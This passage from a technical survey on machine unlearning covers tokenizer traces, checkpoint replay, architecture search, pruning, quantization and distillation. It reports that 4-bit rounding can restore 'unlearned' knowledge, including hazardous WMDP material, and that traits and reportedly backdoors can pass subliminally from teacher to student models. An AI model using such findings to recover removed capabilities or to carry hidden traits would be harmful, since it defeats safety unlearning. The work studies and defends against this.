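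Training a new tokenizer on the remaining text removes the deleted data's trace from the tokenizer and takes little computation. But a language model learns a separate list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token, so if the vocabulary changes, the model must at least learn new embeddings. Getting exactly the model that would have existed without the deleted data requires retraining from the beginning.

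### SolidGoldMagikarp

The best-known leftover token is " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a space in front. In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins noticed that some of OpenAI's models couldn't repeat it and might answer "distribute" instead. SolidGoldMagikarp was the name of a Reddit user who had posted very often in a forum where people count upwards, one number per post. The usual explanation is that the text used to build the tokenizer included many of these posts, so the name became a token, while the text used to train the models included few or none. On this account, the token's embedding was barely trained and stayed close to its random starting values.

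OpenAI hasn't confirmed this account, and the case didn't involve a deletion request, but a deletion request could leave a similar trace. If a developer removed all of a user's posts and retrained the model without them but kept the old tokenizer, the user's name would be a token that the model had never seen in training. Anyone with the weights could search for embeddings that training had barely changed and find the name among them. Exact unlearning of the weights would therefore make the trace in the tokenizer easier to notice.

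Such tokens can also spread to other companies' models. Tong and colleagues mention "davidjl", part of another Reddit username, which appears in OpenAI's tokenizers. Hayase and colleagues found that Meta built Llama 3's tokenizer by copying all 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's and adding 27,744 of its own. Olmo 3's tokenizer derives from the same OpenAI vocabulary. A user who persuaded OpenAI to train a new tokenizer without their posts would still have to ask Meta and the Allen Institute to do the same, even though those two may never have held the posts that produced the token.

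## Evidence from checkpoint selection and architecture search

When a developer saves 100 checkpoints during training and releases the one with the best validation score, that choice can carry at most 6.6 bits of information. Continuing training from a checkpoint that has already learned from a deleted record can preserve far more of the deleted data, because the developer keeps billions of weights that the record helped to set.

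### Early stopping

A network that trains for too long starts to memorize its training data, and its validation score gets worse. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways to avoid this. In post-hoc selection, the developer trains for a fixed number of epochs (passes over the data) and keeps the checkpoint with the best validation score. In patience-based early stopping, the developer stops training when the score has not improved for a set number of epochs, called the patience, and keeps the best checkpoint so far.

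In a hypothetical example, a developer uses 200 validation records to decide when to stop training, and stops after two epochs without improvement. Two people then ask the developer to delete their validation records, both of which the model had classified correctly only at epoch 3.

| Epoch | Correct before deletion (of 200) | Correct after deletion (of 198) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 158 | 158 |
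| 3 | 163 | 161 |
| 4 | 161 | 161 |
| 5 | 162 | 162 |

Before the deletion, neither epoch 4 nor epoch 5 beats epoch 3, so the developer stops and releases the model from epoch 3. Without the two records, epoch 5 scores best and training would have continued.

A developer who uses post-hoc selection over these five epochs can release the copy from epoch 5. With early stopping, the right checkpoint may not exist yet, so the developer has to resume training from epoch 5 until the stopping rule ends it.

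No one appears to have tested what an attacker can learn from the choice of checkpoint alone. The closest evidence comes from *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* (2020), which used validation data to compute a penalty during training, a heavier use than early stopping. Attacks on the validation records still had an advantage of less than 1% over guessing on every dataset. This makes a large leak from early stopping unlikely for typical records. But the advantage is an average, so a few people could still be exposed, and attacks have improved since 2020.

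Developers who train with differential privacy can often stop early without additional privacy loss. The guarantee for a private run covers all its noisy updates, so a stopping rule that uses only those updates reveals nothing more about the data. *MammothDP* (2026) uses such a rule to stop training private decision trees. Stopping early doesn't automatically lower the run's ε, because the developer can't know in advance when the run will stop, but the developer can use the remaining privacy budget for other private computations on the same data.

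A score calculated directly from private data needs its own noise. *Pre-trained Perceptual Features Improve Differentially Private Image Generation* (2022) points out that choosing the best iteration by comparing generated images with the private training images would violate privacy. It uses a noisy substitute, with ten times as much noise as the main training objective, so that the choice uses little of the privacy budget. *Differentially Private Model Merging* (2026) explains that, under standard accounting, an average of several checkpoints from one private run is no more private than the least private checkpoint in it, which is usually the latest.

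### Starting from weights that trained on the deleted data

Models forget only some of what they memorized when they train on other data, so traces of deleted records may remain. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) tested this with samples that an attack could extract from models of computer code. After three epochs of fine-tuning, the attack failed on only about 30% of those samples. Forgetting was uneven, and in one model fine-tuning reduced the share of the test's software licences that were memorized from 69% to 6%.

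Continued pretraining had an even smaller effect in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026). The share of outputs that copied at least 50 tokens in a row from the original corpus fell from 13.6% to 11.4%. However, a third of the new training mixture still came from that corpus, so copying would probably have fallen further if the developers had left the corpus out entirely.

Statistical traces of training data can remain after an attacker can no longer extract the text. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) reports a test that still detected the order of a model's training data after 70,000 further training steps, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁶. The test pools tens of thousands of text samples, so the result doesn't show that anyone could detect a single record.

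*TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (Abascal, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether an attacker can detect single pretraining records. The attacker can query only the fine-tuned model, which may have no label for the image. For example, the original model may have learned to recognize a hundred kinds of object, and the fine-tuned one only breeds of pet. The attacker pretrains and fine-tunes shadow models with and without the image, then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their full lists of confidence scores. The attack detected pretraining images even in some models fine-tuned with differential privacy, because the guarantee covered only the fine-tuning step.

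Heuristic unlearning also starts from weights trained on the forget set, and its result depends on how the model reached those weights. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of the same language models on four datasets in four orders, then unlearned one dataset, a collection of safe refusals, in the same way each time. For the smallest Llama model, one common method lowered the log-probability of the refusals by 5.3 to 7.9 when the model had trained on them earlier, but by only 0.18 when it had trained on them last. The resulting loss of accuracy on a mathematics test also varied by more than 20% between orders.

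Yu and colleagues prove for linear models that this kind of unlearning magnifies differences between two starting points. Each step multiplies part of the difference by a factor greater than one, so a factor of 1.1 makes that part about 117 times larger after 50 steps. The two models can't both end up close to the same retrained model, so a method that uses only the current weights and the forget set can't be right for both. The proof doesn't cover methods that also use the retained data or earlier checkpoints.

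### Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint

A developer who has a checkpoint from before the model first trained on the forget set can return to it and continue training on only the retained data. If training is deterministic and the retained records keep their places in the order, this produces the same model as retraining from scratch with the original settings, because the two runs are identical up to that checkpoint. If training takes several epochs, the checkpoint must come from the first epoch, because the model has trained on every record by the end of it.

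The old settings may still depend on the deleted data:

- **Data order.** A random shuffle doesn't depend on what the records contain. But if a classifier trained on the forget set picked the documents for the last phase of training, the order does.
- **Learning-rate schedule.** Some schedules lower the learning rate whenever the validation score stops improving, so a deleted validation record can affect when that happens. Others spread the decrease over a planned number of steps, which often depends on how much data there was before the deletion.
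- **Stopping.** If the developer trains for exactly as many steps as before, the deleted data may have helped to set that number. If the developer applies the stopping rule again, the retained data determine when to stop.

A developer who retrains a model can repeat one choice and inherit another. In Vahedifar and colleagues' experiments, the retrained control inherits the original model's patience of 10 or 15 epochs, depending on the dataset, but repeats early stopping, so it can stop at a different epoch.

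Unlearning also needs to roll back the optimizer's state. Popular optimizers keep running averages of past gradients, which can carry the influence of deleted data into later training steps even after it has been removed from the weights. *Form and Function* (2026) tested a method that rebuilds both the weights and these averages by replaying a recent window of data. The result can come close to full retraining if all the deleted data lie inside the window, but the method works less well for older data.

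If no clean checkpoint exists, the developer can go back part of the way and add noise. Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, prove a certified guarantee for this when each training step uses the whole dataset, so that only the starting weights are clean. The noise they prescribe for a run of T steps, of which the developer repeats the last K, is proportional to

h(K) = [(1 + ηLn/(n − m))^(T−K) − 1] · (1 + ηL)^K,

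where n is the number of records, m is the number deleted, η is the step size and L limits how fast the gradient can change. The noise falls to zero only if the developer goes all the way back. With T = 100, ηL = 0.01 and few deletions, repeating the last 50 steps lowers the noise by just 38% compared with repeating none, and repeating the last 90 lowers it by 85%. The guarantee compares the result with retraining at the same step size for the same number of steps, so it doesn't cover how the developer chose either.

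A clean checkpoint may be so old that the developer can't afford to repeat the training since then, and releasing it would discard everything the model learned later. In *Revisiting the Past*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) fine-tune such a checkpoint on the forget set, record how the weights change, and subtract a multiple of that change from the final model. This worked better than measuring the change on the final model, which had already been trained on that data, and it remained useful when the checkpoint was hundreds of billions of tokens old. But the method only estimates the forget set's effect, so the final weights can keep traces of the data.

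### Replaying training from logs

A developer needs to know every random choice in a training run to repeat it exactly. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) records the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rate for each small batch. After a deletion request, the system returns to the last checkpoint saved before training used any of the deleted examples. It then repeats the later steps, replacing each deleted example with a dummy that has no effect on the loss.

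The method worked exactly in every test. When 5% of the examples were deleted for a model with 2.8 billion parameters, every weight matched that of a separate run of the same procedure that still had access to the original data store. However, the replay took 3,136 seconds, almost as long as the original run's 3,183. If m deleted examples lie at random places in a single pass, the developer must repeat about m/(m + 1) of the training on average, even with a checkpoint at every step. That is half the run for one example and 95% for 20.

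The experiments also show that "the model trained without the forget set" can mean more than one model. In tests on a smaller model, X removed the deleted examples and packed the rest into new batches, instead of leaving gaps. Each time, the repacked version ended up with different weights from the version with gaps, although both trained on the same retained examples.

Replay reuses the learning rates recorded in the log, so any influence the deleted data had on those rates carries over unchanged to the new model. The log also keeps the identifiers of deleted examples, and those identifiers may be personal data. All the tests further trained existing models on a single graphics processor, so they don't show that the method would work for training a large model from scratch on thousands of processors.

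Recent work on auditing suggests that exact replay of larger runs is becoming practical. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reproduced all 2,100 fine-tuning steps it tested on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model trained on a cluster so that an auditor can repeat any step on one device. The order of its training data depends on a random seed and the list of files in the corpus. Removing a document would presumably shift the text that follows it, so replay after a deletion would need placeholders for this model too. Making training exactly repeatable also slows it. *DASH* (2026) reports that making attention, a central operation in language models, deterministic can lower its throughput by up to 37.9%, and proposes a schedule that recovers part of the loss.

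*Machine Unlearning for Federated Socially Fair k-Means Clustering* (2026) gives a formal proof for replay in a much simpler setting, grouping similar records. It proves that its method returns exactly what retraining with the same random seed would. The proof doesn't guarantee the same result as retraining with a new seed if people choose what to delete after seeing the model, which is the problem Gupta and colleagues found in SISA.

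### How DARTS uses validation data

Architecture search can depend on validation data much more closely than early stopping does. In DARTS, Liu and colleagues' method for designing a network's repeating cell, the search starts with every candidate operation active on every connection. The output of a connection is a weighted average in which operation o has the weight

exp(α_o) / Σ exp(α_o′),

where the sum runs over all candidate operations. The developer alternates between two steps of gradient descent. One adjusts the α values to lower the loss on validation data, and the other adjusts the network's ordinary weights to lower the loss on training data. At the end, the developer keeps the two strongest incoming operations for each node and drops the rest.

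This last step should hide most small influences. Suppose three operations on a connection have α values of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.1, which give them weights of 0.46, 0.38 and 0.15. If deleting a photograph lowers the first value to 1.19, the weights change slightly but their ranking stays the same. A change this small affects the design only if two operations are nearly tied. Publishing the unrounded α values would reveal much more.

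Liu and colleagues run the search four times with different random seeds, train each resulting cell briefly, and keep the one with the best validation score. They then discard the weights from the search and train the chosen network from scratch, so the validation data can affect the final model only through its design. The search takes a few days on one graphics processor, compared with 2,000 days or more for some earlier methods, so a developer could feasibly repeat it after a large deletion.

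### Privacy attacks on searched networks

*On the Privacy Risks of Cell-Based NAS Architectures* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports membership inference attacks on ten networks found by architecture search and ten designed by people. When the attacker could see confidence scores on CIFAR-10, nine of the ten searched networks were harder to attack than every human-designed one. The highest attack AUC on a searched network was about 0.68 when the attacker saw only labels, 0.72 with confidence scores and 0.81 with access to the weights.

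Earlier work by Pang and colleagues found searched networks more vulnerable. Huang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a biased sample, because the earlier test used images on which the models were unusually confident. Their own comparison also has a weakness, because five of the searched networks classified only 66–80% of their CIFAR-10 training images correctly, while the human-designed networks all reached about 100%. A network that hasn't fully learned its training images reveals less about them, so incomplete training probably explains part of the searched networks' advantage.

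They also attacked 2,678 of the most accurate designs from a public collection, and the AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.88. The less vulnerable designs more often used average pooling, which blurs fine detail, in the cells that shrink the image. An inherited architecture can therefore make the people in the retained data easier or harder to identify, even if it reveals nothing about anyone whose data guided the search.

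These figures don't show whether an architecture reveals its search data. Huang and colleagues trained each final network on the same images they had used for the search, so the attacks may have detected only what the weights had learned. No published study appears to have attacked an architecture alone. The DARTS code and CIFAR-10 are both public, so researchers could do this by running the search many times with and without a particular photograph and checking whether the resulting designs differ. Judging from how DARTS works, the effect of one photograph is probably small compared with that of the random seed.

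Differential privacy can limit the leak without such a measurement. *Differentially-private Federated Neural Architecture Search* (Singh, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) lets several organizations search for a shared design without pooling their data. Each organization sends only gradients for the α values, with added noise. Rounding the noisy values to a final design uses no further private data, so the design keeps the privacy guarantee. *DPNAS* (2021) instead searches for designs that remain accurate under differentially private training, but such a search doesn't by itself protect the data it uses.

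### Copied architectures

Most developers copy a published design instead of running their own search. Liu and colleagues trained the cell they had found on CIFAR-10 on ImageNet, where its error of 26.7% was close to that of the best earlier search method of its kind. The ImageNet photographs had no influence on the cell's design, so deleting one of them wouldn't require repeating the search. The same applies to a hospital that trains the cell on its own scans. But if the hospital first compares several published designs on those scans and keeps the best, its patients' data have influenced the choice, and it would have to repeat the comparison after a deletion.

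If a person's photograph in CIFAR-10 affected the cell, that influence is now in every network that uses the cell, including networks built by developers who never had the photograph. Those developers couldn't find the influence by searching their own training data, and nothing in the published cell identifies the photograph. Repeating the original search without the photograph might give a different cell, but changing the random seed might too, so a different result alone wouldn't show that the photograph had an effect.

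## Evidence from pruning, quantization and distillation

A pruning mask is also a kind of architecture, because it determines which of a network's connections exist. A DARTS design fits in about 60 bits, but a mask records whether each weight is kept, so it could in principle hold far more information about deleted data.

### How developers choose which weights to delete

The simplest pruning rule deletes the weights closest to zero. If a network has the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.4 and 0.02, deleting half of them gives the mask 1, 0, 1, 0, where 1 means "keep". This rule doesn't use data directly, but the sizes of the weights come from training. Other rules use gradients or the curvature of the loss to estimate how much worse the network would do without each weight.

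Developers who compress a finished language model usually use calibration data, which *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning* (2024) describes as a small set of unlabelled examples. The developer runs these examples through the model and records how strongly each part responds. One rule scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input. A weight of 0.5 with a typical input of 0.1 scores 0.05, and a weight of 0.2 with a typical input of 1 scores 0.2, so the developer deletes the first weight, even though it is larger. Different calibration examples might have led the developer to delete the second weight instead.

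A mask can outlast the weights that produced it. The clearest case is the "lottery ticket" method, which *Membership Inference Attacks on Lottery Ticket Networks* (2021) uses in this form:

1. The developer gives a network random starting weights and trains it.
2. The developer finds the smallest trained weights and records a mask that deletes them.
3. The developer resets the surviving weights to their starting values.
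4. The developer trains the smaller network under the mask.

If the developer removes the forget set after step 2 but keeps the mask, the final weights are never trained on that data, and only the mask connects them to it.

### How much a mask could reveal

In *No Free Prune*, Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024) define a network's effective number of parameters as roughly the number of surviving weights plus the mutual information between the pruning mask and the data. They prove that a network needs many effective parameters to fit noisy data without small changes in the input causing large changes in the output. A very sparse network can therefore do this only if its mask depends heavily on the data. This may explain why masks chosen before training have barely beaten random ones in experiments.

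If a network keeps 5% of its weights, the mask can carry at most 0.29 bits per original weight, or 5.7 bits per surviving weight. Kumar and colleagues argue that lottery ticket masks carry a lot of information about the dataset, while masks chosen without data carry none. But this information is about the dataset as a whole, so the theorem doesn't show that anyone could identify a deleted image from a mask.

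### Attacks on pruned networks

*Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Neural Network Pruning* (Yuan and Zhang, 2022) is an early study of privacy in pruned networks. Yuan and Zhang attacked 255 pruned networks, using seven datasets, four pruning methods and sparsity levels (the share of weights deleted) from 50% to 90%. After pruning each network, they fine-tuned it on the same training data to restore its accuracy. The attacker saw only the network's confidence scores and could measure how much they changed when noise was added to the input.

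When a pruned network was about as accurate as the original, it was usually easier to attack. Yuan and Zhang suggest this is because the second round of training increases memorization and fewer weights have to perform the same task. However, their main charts compare a new attack on the pruned networks with a simpler one on the originals, so the better attack may account for part of the difference. They also ran each experiment only once. Still, pruning widened the gap in confidence between training and test images in most settings, which supports their conclusion.

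These results concern the surviving weights, because the networks had trained on the target images both before and after pruning. Yuan and Zhang also tested a defence that changes only the fine-tuning step, by penalizing differences in the pattern of confidence scores between pairs of images. It reduced the attack's accuracy to around 50%, which is chance, unless the attacker knew about the defence and adapted to it. This drop suggests that the mask was not the main source of the leak, because changing the fine-tuning should have helped less if it had been.

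In *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025) examined how deleted data affect the pruning mask, which specifies the weights to remove. They pruned a ResNet-18 to 60% sparsity, then retrained it without 5% of its data and pruned it again. Only about 58% of the pruned weights were the same both times. They conclude that deleted data have a significant impact on the mask and that people should be able to withdraw their data's influence on it.

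The 58% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Two unrelated masks that each delete 60% of the weights would share 60% of their deletions by chance, so if 58% is the share of one mask's deletions that also appear in the other, the two masks were no more alike than random ones. Losing 5% of the data can hardly explain such a complete change, and it is more likely that small disturbances in training change which weights end up smallest. Xiao and colleagues don't report how much two masks differ when only the random seed changes, so their results don't show how much of the difference is due to the deleted images.

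They also propose a method for updating the mask, called un-pruning. Ordinary unlearning can't update the mask because it leaves the deleted weights at zero. Un-pruning gives those weights nonzero values again, runs an unlearning method on the full network and restores some of the largest weights. It repeats these steps, then prunes the network back to its original sparsity. Un-pruning took between 48 and 1,793 seconds, compared with 6,749 seconds for retraining and repruning at 40% sparsity and 39,235 seconds at 95%.

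Xiao and colleagues report that the updated masks overlap more with those of the repruned networks. But the KL divergence from the repruned network hardly improved for most unlearning methods. At 40% sparsity, it was 19.06 for the original network. After un-pruning, it was at least 19.03 with four of the six methods and 16.47 with the best one. An attack that reconstructs training images did worse after un-pruning, but un-pruning had changed the weights as well as the mask.

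None of these experiments measures what the mask reveals by itself. To measure this, a researcher could find a mask using two groups of images, reset the weights, retrain on only one group, and run the attack on the other. Until then, the safest course is to prune again after a deletion. This takes little computation if the developer prunes a finished model once, but the lottery ticket method requires training the full network again.

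### Why rounding can undo unlearning

To quantize a network to N bits per weight, the developer takes the largest absolute value in a group of weights, calculates the step size

Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1),

and rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of Δ. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give an example in which the largest weight is 200. The step is then 25 with 4 bits and about 1.6 with 8 bits. Suppose unlearning changes one of the weights from 30 to 33. With 8 bits, the stored value changes from 29.7 to 32.8. With 4 bits, it is 25 both before and after, so the unlearning has no effect on that weight.

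Zhang and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on language models trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. The methods use either gradient ascent, which makes the forget set less likely, or negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats the forget set as examples of bad answers. They tested each approach alone and with each of two constraints meant to preserve the model's other abilities. One constraint continues training on retained data, and the other keeps the model's predictions on that data close to the original model's.

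Models unlearned with the four constrained methods kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After their weights were rounded to 4 bits, they had 83% of it. The table shows how closely the models' continuations of passages from the novels matched the real text, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
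| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, predictions kept close | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, predictions kept close | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Gradient ascent, training on retained data | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| NPO, training on retained data | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |

Unconstrained gradient ascent scored zero at every precision, but only because it had ruined the model, which also scored zero on questions about retained data.

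This happens because unlearning usually changes the weights very little. Standard benchmarks use learning rates of 0.00001 or less to avoid damaging the model, while Meta trained Llama 3 8B with a peak rate of 0.0003. Most weights therefore round to the same 4-bit values before and after unlearning, and the compressed model closely resembles a compressed copy of the original.

The missing knowledge was in the weights all along, and the small changes from unlearning had only hidden it. Quantization had not stored the novels, since plain rounding uses no data apart from the weights and didn't restore the text in the retrained model. Using calibration texts to reduce rounding errors, as AWQ and GPTQ do, made little difference. For gradient ascent with predictions kept close, the score on news articles rose from 14.1 to 33.8 with plain rounding, 33.7 with AWQ and 33.2 with GPTQ.

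### Calibration data as a separate trace

Calibration data could still leave their own trace. If a hospital calibrates a model on patients' notes, the notes affect how weights are rounded or deleted, even if the model never trained on them. A patient who asks for deletion would then have reason to ask for a new calibration. Zhang and colleagues' experiments don't test this, because calibration sets for GPTQ and AWQ usually contain general text such as Wikipedia articles. No one appears to have published an attempt to identify the texts in a calibration set.

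Recalibrating after a deletion takes little computation, and a developer can avoid calibrating on private texts. *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning* proposes that the model generate its own calibration texts. But a model that trained on a deleted record might reproduce parts of it in those texts, so the developer should remove the record from the model before generating them.

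The choice of quantizer can also affect the privacy of people whose data remain. In *An Indicator of Membership Inference Security in Post-Training Quantized Models*, Aubinais, Formont and colleagues (2025) propose a way to rank quantizers by how well they resist membership inference, which they test on synthetic and drug discovery data.

### Unlearning methods that survive rounding

Zhang and colleagues' solution, SURE, makes larger changes in fewer places. It updates only the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the forget set, at a learning rate of 0.00005 to 0.0002. When they added it to gradient ascent with predictions kept close, the score on the novels was 16.6 at full precision and 16.4 at 4 bits. But the method is sensitive to its settings, and in one combination the model's score on a test of factual knowledge fell from 6.7 to zero.

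Several later methods follow the same idea. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) concentrates the updates in selected layers and measures the share of edited weights whose 4-bit value changes. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) proposes unlearning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights.

Unlearning with LoRA doesn't always survive quantization, however. *DurableUn* (2026) tested seven existing methods with LoRA on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. Rounding to 8 bits restored nothing, but rounding to 4 bits restored knowledge in the models that had forgotten something. The method with the best forgetting score at full precision, 0.008, was also the most fragile, and its recovery at 4 bits was 18.9 times as large as that score. Testing only at full precision can therefore favour the wrong method.

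In other recent results, quantization brings back less of the forgotten knowledge. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits, including on the hazardous knowledge in WMDP. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looks for weights where small changes in any direction don't restore that knowledge, and reports less recovery with both AWQ and GPTQ.

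*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested its method on the same news articles and novels as Zhang and colleagues. At 4 bits, the score for copying news articles rose from 1.1 to 5.8, still well below the retrained model's 20.1. For the novels, the unlearned model scored 0.9 and the retrained model 14.0. The method therefore passes the test for recovery, but its model is much worse at continuing the novels than one that never trained on them, and that difference is itself a trace of the deleted text, as with Glarou and Jaggi's method.

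When unlearning survives quantization, the weights have changed by more than rounding can erase, but the knowledge may still be present, and further training might restore it quickly.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model. These can be text the teacher generated ("hard labels") or the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token ("soft labels"). If the student starts from random weights, it doesn't inherit information in the teacher's weights that is absent from the teacher's outputs.

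Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether distillation makes unlearning more durable. They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, treating Korean as the ability to remove. They trained a second model, the "oracle", only on the English. They then trained two students to match the oracle's soft labels, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights.

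Both students ended up with nearly the same outputs as the oracle. The researchers then trained all three models on Korean text, trying ten learning rates and judging each model by its fastest relearning. The student that started from the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the oracle, while the student that started from random weights relearned it at about the oracle's speed. Training a model to match the outputs of one that never saw the data is therefore not enough to remove what it learned from that data, even when the match is almost perfect.

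A developer wouldn't have an oracle to copy, so Lee and colleagues next produced teachers with three ordinary unlearning methods and distilled each one into a fresh network of the same size. The students relearned Korean far more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle. Results were similar for a 300-million-parameter model that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The weakest student in that experiment came from a poor teacher, made with the RMU method, that had only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still had 6.8% on multiplication and division. The best teacher had 80% and 1.3%, respectively.

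Training a student from scratch takes a lot of computation. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They call this method UNDO, and the damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = β = 1 the student starts from scratch. Larger values of α made relearning slower but the repair longer. At its strongest setting, the method matched the durability of retraining on filtered data with 60–80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, while filtering requires the developer to classify all of it.

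The results were less clear on WMDP. With Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, UNDO slowed relearning but lowered the general knowledge score by 4.88%, and some other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, because they used only 0.015% as much text as Google used for pretraining.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A second finding about distillation seems to point the other way. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported "subliminal learning", in which a student picks up a trait from training data unrelated to that trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the usual experiment. A researcher tells the teacher to love cats, has it answer unrelated requests, fine-tunes the student on the answers, and asks the student about animals. Number sequences produced the strongest effects.

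*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeats this experiment with two open models. It uses 10,000 number sequences, filtered to remove any visible reference to the trait, and tests the student with 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" Some students answer "cat" in character, as in the reply "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" quoted in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). A student can therefore learn a trait from the teacher's outputs even after every mention of it has been removed.

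Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. As a simplified example, suppose each model has two weights, a and b, that both start at 0. Its preference for cats equals a, and its output on number sequences equals a + b. Training the teacher to prefer cats raises a to 1, which also raises its output on numbers to 1. The student then trains only to match that output. Gradient descent raises both of its weights equally and stops at a = b = 0.5. The student ends up with half of the teacher's preference for cats, although it never trained on data about cats.

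The same happens in larger models when the changes are small. Let v be the teacher's change from the shared starting weights, and let the matrix J describe how the outputs on the unrelated data respond to small changes in the weights. The student's first step of size η is ηJᵀJv. Its inner product with v is η‖Jv‖², which can't be negative, so this step doesn't move the student away from the teacher. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) gives a similar analysis of a single step. If the student starts from different weights, its output on numbers and its tendency to favor cats may depend on different weights, so training it to match the teacher's numbers needn't change that tendency.

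Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that transfer requires the same starting weights. Newer experiments contradict this. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned many students on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal and compared each student with control students whose teachers had no such preference.

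| How teacher and student are related | Students above every control | Median increase among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

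The increase is in the probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal. The first four rows are for Pythia models with 160 million parameters. In every row, more students beat all the controls than chance would explain. Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, so the effect isn't only a by-product of LoRA. But the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary text.

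Part of the transfer comes from how often the teacher uses each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only those frequencies, the Pythia students still showed 40–92% of the effect. With soft labels, some of the signal comes from the probabilities the teacher assigns to animal names, even where no animal appears in the text. When the researchers removed those names from the training objective, almost nothing passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one, although some transfer remained within a single model.

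### When each finding applies

The two findings are compatible because the teachers behave differently. Lee and colleagues' teachers had unlearned the ability, so they gave the student little useful information about Korean or multiplication. In the subliminal experiments, the teacher has the trait and shows it when asked. A preference for an animal is also much simpler than a language, and a slight shift in many outputs may be enough to convey it. Most experiments on subliminal learning concern such preferences, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which backdoors and some simple capabilities also passed to the student.

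A developer who wants to remove a hazardous capability should therefore unlearn it in the teacher first and then distil into fresh weights. Filtering the teacher's outputs is a weaker safeguard, especially if the student starts from the same model. Fresh weights make subliminal transfer much weaker but don't rule it out. Lee and colleagues' relearning tests would probably have detected a large hidden transfer of Korean or multiplication, but those tests didn't cover preferences or backdoors.

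Distillation doesn't give a person who requests deletion the same protection as retraining. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the teacher had trained on the forget set, and the researchers used Korean documents again as inputs to train the student. They measured how quickly the student relearned a whole language, which doesn't show whether an attacker could still detect one of those documents.

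## What an end-to-end forgetting guarantee would have to state and prove

A model that relearns a removed skill slowly may still reveal that one person's document was in its training data, so a guarantee has to state exactly what it promises. Certified unlearning does this for the weights at fixed settings. To extend it to a whole pipeline, a developer has to define the pipeline, decide what observers can see, and find a way to cover each tuning, selection and compression choice.

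### The definition

Let P be the whole pipeline. It takes a dataset D and returns a pair (c, θ), where c lists every pipeline choice (tokenizer, data mixture, learning rate and so on) and θ is the weights. Let U be the deletion procedure, which receives the forget set F, the pair P(D) and some stored records T(D). The pipeline has an end-to-end (ε, δ) guarantee if, for every permitted F and every set W of possible pairs,

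Pr[U(F, P(D), T(D)) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε · Pr[P(D∖F) ∈ W] + δ,

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged.

This unpublished definition adapts the one by Sekhari and colleagues. It makes P the whole pipeline, so running P on D∖F means making every choice again, and it counts the choices as part of the output. If the developer keeps the choices secret, the guarantee still covers the weights, because hiding part of an output can't reveal more about the data. The earlier example of 200 answers fails the definition, because keeping the old penalty always gives a different model from choosing the penalty again.

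A choice may also differ between two runs by chance. Suppose a random search picks the higher of two learning rates 60% of the time on the full data and 55% of the time without the forget set. A developer who keeps the old rate needs an ε of at least ln(0.45/0.40), or about 0.12, to cover that choice. The randomness of the search hides much of the forget set's influence, but measuring these percentages would take thousands of searches.

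### What the developer has to fix first

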